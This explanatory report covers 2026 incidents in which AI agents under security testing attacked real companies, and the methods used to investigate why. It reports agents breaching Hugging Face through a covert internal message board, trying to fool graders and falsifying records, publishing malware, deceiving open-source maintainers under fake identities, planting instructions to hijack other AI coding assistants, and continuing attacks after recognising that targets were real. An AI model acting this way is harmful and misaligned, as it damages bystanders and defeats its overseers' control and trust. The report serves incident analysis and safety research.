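# Why advanced AI models cause unexpected harm during security tests

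## How AI models are security-tested, and what an explanation of harm must cover

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), test how well new language models can hack, partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. They usually test an agent, which is a language model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line or a browser. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had attacked real organisations or people that nobody had told them to attack.

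Developers and outside critics have offered many explanations, from bad network settings to flaws in the way the models learn. Some of these explanations are compatible, even though they seem to conflict. Understanding why requires knowing how a security test works and what needs to be explained.

### How a test runs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, the rules, the tools and any standing instructions. In the loop, the model writes some text, which typically includes a command. Software runs the command and adds the result, or the error message, to what the model reads next. The loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. A grader, often a simple program,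 turns the submission into a score.

A model by itself only produces text, so it can act only through the software around it. Kirgis and colleagues use "scaffold" for the tools, prompts and feedback loops, and "harness" for the infrastructure that hosts the agent's computer, records the run and handles the grading. The agent's computer normally sits inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything outside. OpenAI's technical report on its models' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face describes a sandbox that could offer a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software, with separate controls on the network. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal service that fetched packages for them, and even a closed sandbox may have a limited connection of this kind.

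Tests vary widely in length. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows 150 steps for attacks on websites and 500 for attacks that move through an internal network, with a two-hour limit on each task. One of the longer tests is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack chain. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports budgets of up to 100 million tokens for this test (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to the company's later alignment assessment.

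Many of these tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a target system. Anthropic used the 40 such tasks in *Cybench* (2024) when it began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises tasks of this kind for being unrealistic and representing defenders' monitoring poorly. It explains why AISI moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a mix of operating systems and working defences. A good simulation can look like a real company, so a target's resemblance to one is weak evidence that the target is real.

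### One task from prompt to score

Suppose a tester writes a task about a made-up haulage firm, Quillmoor Haulage. The prompt gives the agent a role (a security specialist probing the firm), the address of one machine, and a goal. The agent must retrieve and submit a line of random letters and digits from a file somewhere on that machine that only an administrator can open. The prompt also describes the environment as a simulation without internet access. It doesn't prescribe a method, because the test measures whether the agent can find one.

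The agent lists the services on the machine and finds a staff login page and an old file store. It tries the login page for a while but gets only error messages. In the file store, it finds a password that a fictional employee left in a backup. The agent uses the password to log in to an ordinary account, then exploits another weakness to gain administrator access. After 140 commands and fifty minutes, it opens the file and submits the flag. A short program compares the submitted text with the right answer and records a pass.

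Now suppose a technician has left the sandbox connected to the internet, the target machine has crashed, and a real firm called Quillmoor Haulage has a website. The agent gets no reply from its target, looks beyond the sandbox, finds the real firm and breaks into its systems. It finds no flag, so the program records a fail, just as it would for an agent that gave up after ten minutes. If the agent had broken into the testers' own server and copied the flag from there, the program would have recorded a pass.

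Kirgis and colleagues object to pass/fail scoring because it ignores how the model got its result. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) do check this in *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 tasks built from real software vulnerabilities, where capturing the flag is necessary but not sufficient for success. A second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the first used the intended vulnerability or an unrelated shortcut. This keeps shortcuts from counting as successes, but it doesn't protect bystanders, because the check happens after the attack.

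### An instruction to attack, with the filters off

Released models usually come with cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Testers often switch these off because if a filter blocks half of an agent's commands, a low score mostly reflects the filter. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the aim is to measure what the underlying model can do, and OpenAI and Wang and colleagues give much the same reason.

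Testers decide separately whether to allow internet access. Anthropic intended its tests to run without it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately allowed it because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools.

Switching off the classifiers still leaves a model with some protection. The Anthropic models in the company's July disclosure still had their safety training, which shapes what a model is inclined to do. AISI also relied on such training, and had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training to avoid actions such as deceiving strangers. The testers were therefore depending on safety training that they had not fully checked.

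In these tests, a capable model is under orders to break into something. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reproduces an AISI prompt that instructs the agent to compromise three networks and retrieve the final flag. Anthropic describes a task of this kind as "by design an instruction to attack". It is therefore not surprising in itself when an agent breaks into a machine during such a test. Harm is unexpected when it falls outside the scope of the test, either because the agent attacked a target that was never part of the exercise or because it used methods the testers never meant to allow, such as deceiving a real person.

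The testers had often not written down the scope. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were allowed targets. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Inside AI Policy that the agents in AISI's test went "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" without breaking any explicit prohibition. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled classifiers.

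Harm is therefore "unexpected" here if the testers did not intend it, whether or not their instructions ruled it out. This standard seems right, because a human specialist with an equally vague contract would still know not to send malware to a stranger. But it does not settle how much of the fault lies with the model and how much with the people who wrote the prompt.

### Five terms

Explanations of the incidents rely on a handful of technical words, some of which people use loosely.

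In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. If the grader checks only the result, training can strengthen bad ways of getting it as well as good ones.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. This text is often the best available clue to why an agent did something, but it is incomplete. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models often broke the rules of a test without mentioning it in their chain of thought.

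Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Most examples are fairly mild. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that copied a fix from a project's later history, and others that edited the evaluation code to make it report success. AISI's related term, "cheating", covers any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut to a goal. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

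A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact, such as a citation of a document it invented. An agent is not hallucinating when it repeats its testers' false claim that it has no internet access, because the testers misinformed it.

Misalignment is a model's lasting tendency to act against what its developers and users intend. A model can be misaligned without having a secret plan. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that agents don't need an agenda of their own to do damage, and Anthropic calls its models' behaviour misaligned though it reports no sign that they had any goal beyond the assigned task.

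### Four questions about cause

Engineers could explain the agent's break-in at the real Quillmoor Haulage in four ways that can all be right. One engineer blames the open internet connection. Another blames the crashed target, since the agent would never have left its target if the task had worked. A third says a well-behaved agent would have noticed that the website was real and stopped. A fourth asks what in the training produced an agent that doesn't stop.

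Their answers address different questions, and each question needs a different experiment. Closing the connection would stop any agent from reaching the real firm that way, so the connection made the action possible. Repairing the target would probably let the same agent solve the task as intended, so the crash was the trigger. A different model in the same broken set-up may stop at the real website, in which case the difference lies in a tendency of the model. If changing the training reduces that tendency, that is evidence of where it came from.

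The explanations in circulation sort as follows.

| Question | Candidate explanations | What to change in order to check |
|---|---|---|
| What made the action possible? | Flawed software around the model; immature engineering practice | The sandbox, the network, the monitoring |
| What triggered it? | Unsolvable tasks; very long runs; contact between agents | The task and the conditions of the run |
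| What tendency in the model produced it? | Hallucination; motivated reasoning (reasoning bent towards the conclusion that lets the task continue); recklessness (carrying on despite signs of possible harm) | The model, with the set-up held fixed |
| Where did the tendency come from? | Training that rewards shortcuts; limits on predicting what deep-learning systems will do | The training |

A few of these placements are rough. Immature engineering practice can also produce triggers, since a team that doesn't check its tasks will eventually give an agent an impossible one. The limits on prediction fit least well, because they help explain how training could leave a tendency in place without the developer finding it before the test, but they don't create the tendency.

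Others have divided the problem differently. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) models its approach on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and distinguishes system-related, contextual and cognitive factors. Its example of a system-related factor, dangerous material in the training data, belongs in the last row of the table. Its example of a cognitive factor, a misunderstood request, is closest to the tendency row. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to cover a similar range of factors. According to The Decoder, its list includes the conditions of the incident, the safeguards in force, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

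The four questions matter because people regularly use an answer to one to rebut an answer to another. Willison's point about open internet access and missing classifiers explains well what made AISI's incident possible. It doesn't fully explain the incident, because AISI allowed internet access throughout but found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, so that the task seemed to have no legitimate solution. This trigger doesn't complete the explanation either, because agents went out of scope in some runs even with the correct instructions.

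Anthropic's own account did not keep the questions separate. In July 2026, it judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, as though more of one meant less of the other. After a longer investigation, it reported two misaligned tendencies, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but in the same assessment it still held that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* likewise names a failure of operational security alongside the two alignment issues. These claims are consistent, because the open connection explains how the models could reach real companies and the tendencies explain what they did once they got there. Anthropic also searched its training for the origin of the tendencies and found no single root cause.

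The distinction also affects what a fix achieves. Sealing the sandbox would have prevented the attacks, but it would not make a reckless model more careful, and that model may next run somewhere that needs an open connection.

Most real conflicts between explanations are within a single row of the table. For example, if an agent attacked a company because it sincerely mistook the company's servers for part of the exercise, it did not attack because it had talked itself into that belief in order to keep going. Anthropic did change its mind on this point. In July it largely accepted its models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, but it later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

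## What the agents did in the 2026 incidents

The earliest of these incidents happened in January 2026, when an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test. Anthropic did not find it until August. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google did not confirm this until September. OpenAI made the first public disclosure on 21 July, and its incident was by far the largest.

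### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, in which each agent must exploit one specified vulnerability in a real program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI resumed its ExploitGym runs on 7 July after a short pause and launched tens of thousands of agents. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. About 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but without its cyber classifiers.

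Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But the sandboxes all fetched software through the same internal package service, and agents could see traces of one another's activity there. OpenAI found that agents had begun using this service to exchange messages during training in May. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking if anyone could upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the service, and on 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of it. Their activity knocked it offline on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the old messages, and let testing resume.

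Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, through a flaw in the package service that was unknown to its maker. By that evening they also had a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what came next. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent wrote and did. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made some mistakes, so the figures are estimates.

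The main board began when an agent concluded that its task could not be solved as intended and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave themselves names, divided up the work and assigned jobs to each other. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents agreed to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

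Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without exploiting the target. According to METR, they could have earned a perfect score by submitting these flags. They didn't submit them because they had read in the ExploitGym paper about its check for unintended shortcuts. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, but the agents didn't know this. They warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, in case a scorer later found a flag in their transcripts and disqualified them.

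The agents therefore spent most of their effort on making an illegitimate answer look legitimate. Some tried to swap their targets for easier versions, and others looked for ways to interfere with the grading. Knowing more about how the scorer worked would have helped with both, so they turned to Hugging Face, which hosts a lot of material about AI tests. On 9 July, an agent noticed a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at a similar test. The next day, a second agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and shared them on the board.

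Early on 11 July, this second agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on them. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. METR estimates that about 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 agents it counted as active on the board when the attack began to grow quickly.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets for its live service. They started with control of one worker and, in under 13 hours, gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They collected credentials for the company's databases and internal messaging, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also altered a private repository and proposed that the change be adopted, but it never went into use.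 The agents also took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and stored their files in someone's account at an unnamed storage company.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had no general method for fooling the scorer, so the break-in had not achieved its purpose. It was also unnecessary, since the flags they already had would have passed.

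OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR's explanation fits the record better, because the agents could already produce any flag they needed and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But with 700 agents involved, some were probably looking for solutions too.

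Some agents also falsified their own records, and METR found small-scale tampering of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security breach. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Separately, an alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July because agents in tests that were still running had attacked OpenAI's own research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and had regained administrator access to the package service with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

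OpenAI stopped the tests. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own breach. The two companies had been investigating the same attack, OpenAI from its source and Hugging Face from its target. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day and said it was working with Hugging Face on a forensic investigation. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

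### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its security tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It published them on 30 July. None of the affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusions.

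That first search missed some runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this process found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases is a good sign, but we can't tell from it how many unknown ones the AI reviewer might have missed.

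All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, an outside company that runs security tests for several AI developers. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs and four models, and one agent worked alone in each run.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in four of the seven runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's web domain. In each run, the agent had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. The agents took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that they also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model recognised at some point in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that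 reason. Anthropic judged in July that this incident had the most serious impact of the first three.

Claude Mythos 5's attack reached a much wider set of systems, most of which it had not targeted. It set out to publish a malicious software package for its fictional target to install from PyPI, the public repository from which most users of the Python programming language install software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried to get a phone number to obtain one, and then money to pay for the number. After those attempts failed, it found another email provider and published three versions of the package.

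The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 had not known that the company existed, but it used the credentials that the package collected there to get into the company's database. Anthropic is more worried by this run than by any of the others, because the agent carried on through strong evidence that it was on the real internet. (Its stated reason was that it believed the environment was simulated.)

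The third model was an unnamed research model, used only inside Anthropic and roughly as capable as Mythos 5. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets online and broke into one company's web application. It spent a long time checking whether the internet it had found was real, and at first concluded that it was not. Later it noticed that the compromised machine belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and ended the attack.

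This is the best behaviour in the four incidents, but it may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns.

The fourth model, the early version of Opus 4.6, tried to abandon its task before it did any damage, but it had no way to do so and then broke into third-party systems. Anthropic has investigated this run less closely than the others, partly because it discovered the run later. Its preliminary view is that the incident was no more severe than the other three.

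### AISI's cyber ranges

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The test compared two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI stopped every run within about an hour, then reviewed the records and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic dates AISI's public report to 4 August.

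A single agent running on Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions in one long effort. According to passages from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces, the agent searched the internet for words connected with its task and found an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. It wrote a change containing malicious code and submitted it for approval.

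The project's human maintainers had to approve the change, so the agent looked them up and wrote to them under invented names. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants into running the code. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It then posted a favourable review from a second fake account, timed to look like an independent opinion. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it.

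The agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, agents that should have been working separately made contact, but here they did so on a public website and on a far smaller scale.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recover accounts by reusing access tokens that another agent had left behind. Its other action involved a server on the public internet that carried attack code. OpenAI says that the set-up did not work and that it has no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

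Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5's came from nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. AISI found no such actions in a combined 44 runs of the other five models. This suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to the behaviour. But the runs were not independent, since some agents picked up what earlier ones had left, so a fifth is probably too high an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such actions by itself.

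AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says a few actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It also admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, where a careful person, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agent.

### Other tests run by Irregular

Irregular's tests also led to incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular to the problem, Irregular told OpenAI about a case involving OpenAI's models. Much as in the Opus 4.7 runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real web domain, the environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model broke into the real website. OpenAI believes the model mistook the site for part of the simulation.

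Meta's incident became public on 5 August, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Its Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a test and hacked another company, which Meta has not named. The technology publication The Information broke the story, and Meta then confirmed it to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted by The News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. The more serious claim, that the model changed the hacked company's internal systems, comes from one unnamed source in The Information's report, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

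In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a capture-the-flag exercise. Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional company in the task again shared its name with a real one, and internet access was again left open by accident. In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped each time it identified its target as a real company. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly took no information.

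The claim that Gemini ended each intrusion immediately comes from Google. If it is right, Gemini behaved better than most of the other models. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal was about to report them. According to a passage that Willison quotes, Google had seen no need to disclose the incidents because the model had caused no harm and had stopped immediately each time.

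### Incidents beyond the security tests

Several other cases emerged in September and October, some of which had little to do with security testing. Willison has kept a running list of the cases. Outside researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public repository for software written in the Ruby language. Some of the same researchers found that agents on an apparent web research task had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites and found edits by OpenAI agents, failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

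The edits to Wikipedia's practice pages seem to have started on 12 May, the same day an OpenAI agent posted its first request on the internal package service. The agents may have been unconnected, but OpenAI researchers told METR that the models in the Hugging Face attack had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, so both cases could well reflect the same tendency.

The list also includes a Medicare breach, which the journalist Victoria Kim mentioned in an October report from the Australian parliament. Kim quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer as saying that the company has since added monitoring so that staff can halt training if its models go online in ways they are not supposed to. Agents at Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, according to the New York Times. The department did not process them.

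### The incidents side by side

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and the smaller one at OpenAI, all happened in tests that Irregular built or ran, with an internet connection that should have been closed, so they are not independent failures. But they allow a rough comparison of how different models behave after the same kind of mistake. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while Anthropic's research model stopped, as did Gemini, according to Google.

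In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke through a block on direct internet access, whereas AISI had deliberately opened the connection before its incident. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where a model could look for the flag, but METR found that OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned them that any other approach would fail. OpenAI's agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it.

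| Incident | Internet access | What the prompt said | Number of agents | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Closed; agents broke through | Use only the specified vulnerability | About 1,200 in contact; about 700 in the attack | Code run on 41 production workers; credentials, private data and four code repositories taken |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | No internet access; no limits on where to look | 4, working separately | One company's user data downloaded and records deleted |
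| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | Same | 1 | Malicious package run on 15 systems; a security company's database accessed |
| Anthropic: research model | Open by mistake | Same | 1 | One company's web application compromised |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | Same | 1 | Third-party systems broken into |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Open on purpose | Break into the simulated networks; no rule against deceiving people | 10, some reusing what others had left | No real-world harm found; fake identities used on real people |
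| OpenAI: Irregular's test | Open by mistake | Find hidden information | Unclear | One real website broken into |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Open by mistake | Unclear | Unclear | One company hacked; its internal systems reportedly changed |
| Google: Gemini | Open by mistake | Retrieve information from a fictional company's software | Unclear | Three companies' systems accessed; reportedly no information taken |

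## How investigators work out why an agent acted

The records of the 2026 incidents show in detail what the agents did. Working out why is harder, because a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. Investigators have five main methods: reading the model's chain of thought, asking it questions, rerunning it with edited information, examining its internal activity, and rebuilding the situation in simulation. Anthropic used all five on its own incidents. In its investigation at OpenAI, METR had to rely almost entirely on reading the chain of thought.

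### The case for reading logs

All of these methods draw on the log, the full record of what an agent received, did and submitted. Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers need logs. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its testers and then answers honestly scores the same as one that never considered it. Logs also expose faults in the tests. When Kirgis and colleagues used them to check a customer-service test, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. With those tasks excluded, the average share of tasks that models got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

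Kirgis and colleagues disagree with people who say better tests would make all this reading unnecessary, because no designer can foresee every shortcut. For example, nobody foresaw the message board at OpenAI.

The objection about scale is harder to answer. Many logs are too long for people to read, so AI models read them, and someone then has to check their work. Kirgis and colleagues respond that spotting one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task. That is probably right for an obvious event such as a deleted database, where a person can check every case the AI finds. It is less convincing for motives, which are harder to spot and check. Kirgis and colleagues themselves warn against inferring causes from logs without an experiment.

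### Reading the chain of thought

The simplest method is to read what the model wrote before each action. This is part of why METR thinks OpenAI's agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. An AI reader went through the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in task solutions or other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or attempts for about 30. METR thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and it didn't have time to check the results carefully. We can be fairly confident that most of these agents were interested in both, but much less confident about which mattered more.

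A more basic problem is that a model's chain of thought may leave out the real reasons for its actions or give reasons that had no effect on them. This is why Anthropic came to regret its July claims about what its models believed. AISI's investigation of Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub project faced the same problem. In *Alignment investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out that the chain of thought comes from the model under investigation, so it is unclear how anyone could verify it. They add that they could not have understood the incident without the chain of thought.

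As a partial check, Anthropic showed each result the agent had seen during the incident to a fresh copy of the same model, without the rest of the transcript. If the copy recognises that a website is real when the agent had called it "simulated", the agent was able to tell the difference, and something during the run must have affected how it interpreted the result.

### Asking follow-up questions

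Investigators can also cut off a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted the test, and collect the model's answers. Asking the same question at many points shows how the answers change over a run.

An agent's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Anthropic often got different responses to "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" The answers also depend on who the agent is told will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, but in 27% when it was told the answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

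The wording of a question can change the main finding. Järviniemi and colleagues put seven models in the position that Mythos 5 had been in. In some runs they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person, and in others they let it carry on with the task. Six models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers instead asked whether the project's maintainer was real, only three models gave answers that clearly conflicted with their actions.

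Questioning a model may also prompt a thought it didn't have during the original run. Its answer is therefore better evidence of what it can work out when asked than of what it was considering when it acted.

### Rerunning the model with edited information

Resampling avoids some of these problems by testing what the model does. Investigators rerun the model many times from one point in a transcript, with and without a change to something it has read or written, and compare how often it takes the harmful action.

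Suppose that just before the agent broke into the real Quillmoor Haulage, it had written, "This site is part of the simulation." To find out whether that belief led to the attack, investigators rerun the agent 100 times from that point with nothing changed. It attacks in 80 runs and writes that the site may be real in only 10. They then add a ten-year-old company registration to the last page it read and rerun it another 100 times. This time, it writes that the site may be real in 85 runs.

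If the attacks drop to 20, the belief probably mattered a great deal. If there are still 78, the belief probably wasn't causing them, because the model attacked almost as often even after the edit changed what it wrote. If the registration makes no difference to what the model writes, the experiment has failed, because the stated belief hasn't changed and investigators have nothing to compare.

Even when the edit works, the conclusion is only probable. With 100 runs of each version, chance could hide a true drop of ten percentage points. The model may also write that the site could be real while still treating it as fake. And every rerun starts from a transcript that already contains a lot of hacking, so the model may just be continuing that behavior.

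The real experiments follow this logic, but investigators don't want to give the agent access to the internet again. In longer reruns, another AI model therefore makes up the replies from websites and other tools. These replies may not be realistic enough to bring out the agent's normal behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that an agent writes for itself when its record grows too long for its context window. They first made the original summary more neutral, because it already described real people as "personas". They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and ran each model 225 times, varying the number of additions. In both AISI's and Anthropic's experiments, evidence that the targets were real generally changed Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions, unless the evidence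 was completely explicit.

AI models did most of the grading in these experiments, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions more than any single percentage. A grader that is too strict will usually be too strict with both versions.

Anthropic nevertheless trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. For questions about motive, resampling seems to deserve more trust, because it doesn't require the model to know its own reasons or report them honestly. The mistake in July came from relying on the model's own account.

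### Examining the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for things the model never writes down, such as uncertainty about whether a website is fake.

Anthropic used two tools to interpret the model's activations. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary English, which can contain made-up details. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps", so each score covers only one word. Anthropic takes a result more seriously when both tools point to the same idea.

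Explanations of a model's activations can be hard to interpret even when they agree. Anthropic examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It generated five explanations of the activations behind each answer, and at least three showed clear signs of rationalisation for 103 of the answers (4%), the threshold Anthropic set for counting them. One explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". That could reveal a hidden motive, but it could also simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. Anthropic reasonably calls this evidence weak.

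Outsiders can rarely use this method at all, because it requires access to the inside of the model. AISI and METR relied on text.

### Rebuilding the situation in simulation

In a full simulation, investigators write a scenario, and an AI model called an auditor simulates the websites, the tools and the other people. The simulation does not start from a transcript in which the model being tested has already misbehaved. Investigators can run many models through the same scenario and count how often each one does something harmful.

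The best way to find out whether an incident was a fluke is to run models many times in similar situations. Anthropic built a capture-the-flag task with no solution inside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and no other model went above 39%. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios. To imitate the later stages of a long run, each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the next worst model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 32%. Two separate teams found that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to harmful actions.

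The percentages are less reliable. Anthropic's auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, so its figures are probably too high, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. Technical limits can also make such figures too low. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in only 8% of AISI's runs, but it ran out of space in 153 of the 200 runs and might have tried more often with more space.

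Simulation is also a flawed way to find out whether a model believed that its surroundings were fake, because in a simulation that belief is correct. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. Other models may behave better because they recognise the simulation as a test.

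### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research could use few of these methods on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95% of the activity, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't question the model, rerun it or put it in a simulation. Their account of why the agents acted comes from reading records of the activity, without experiments to test it.

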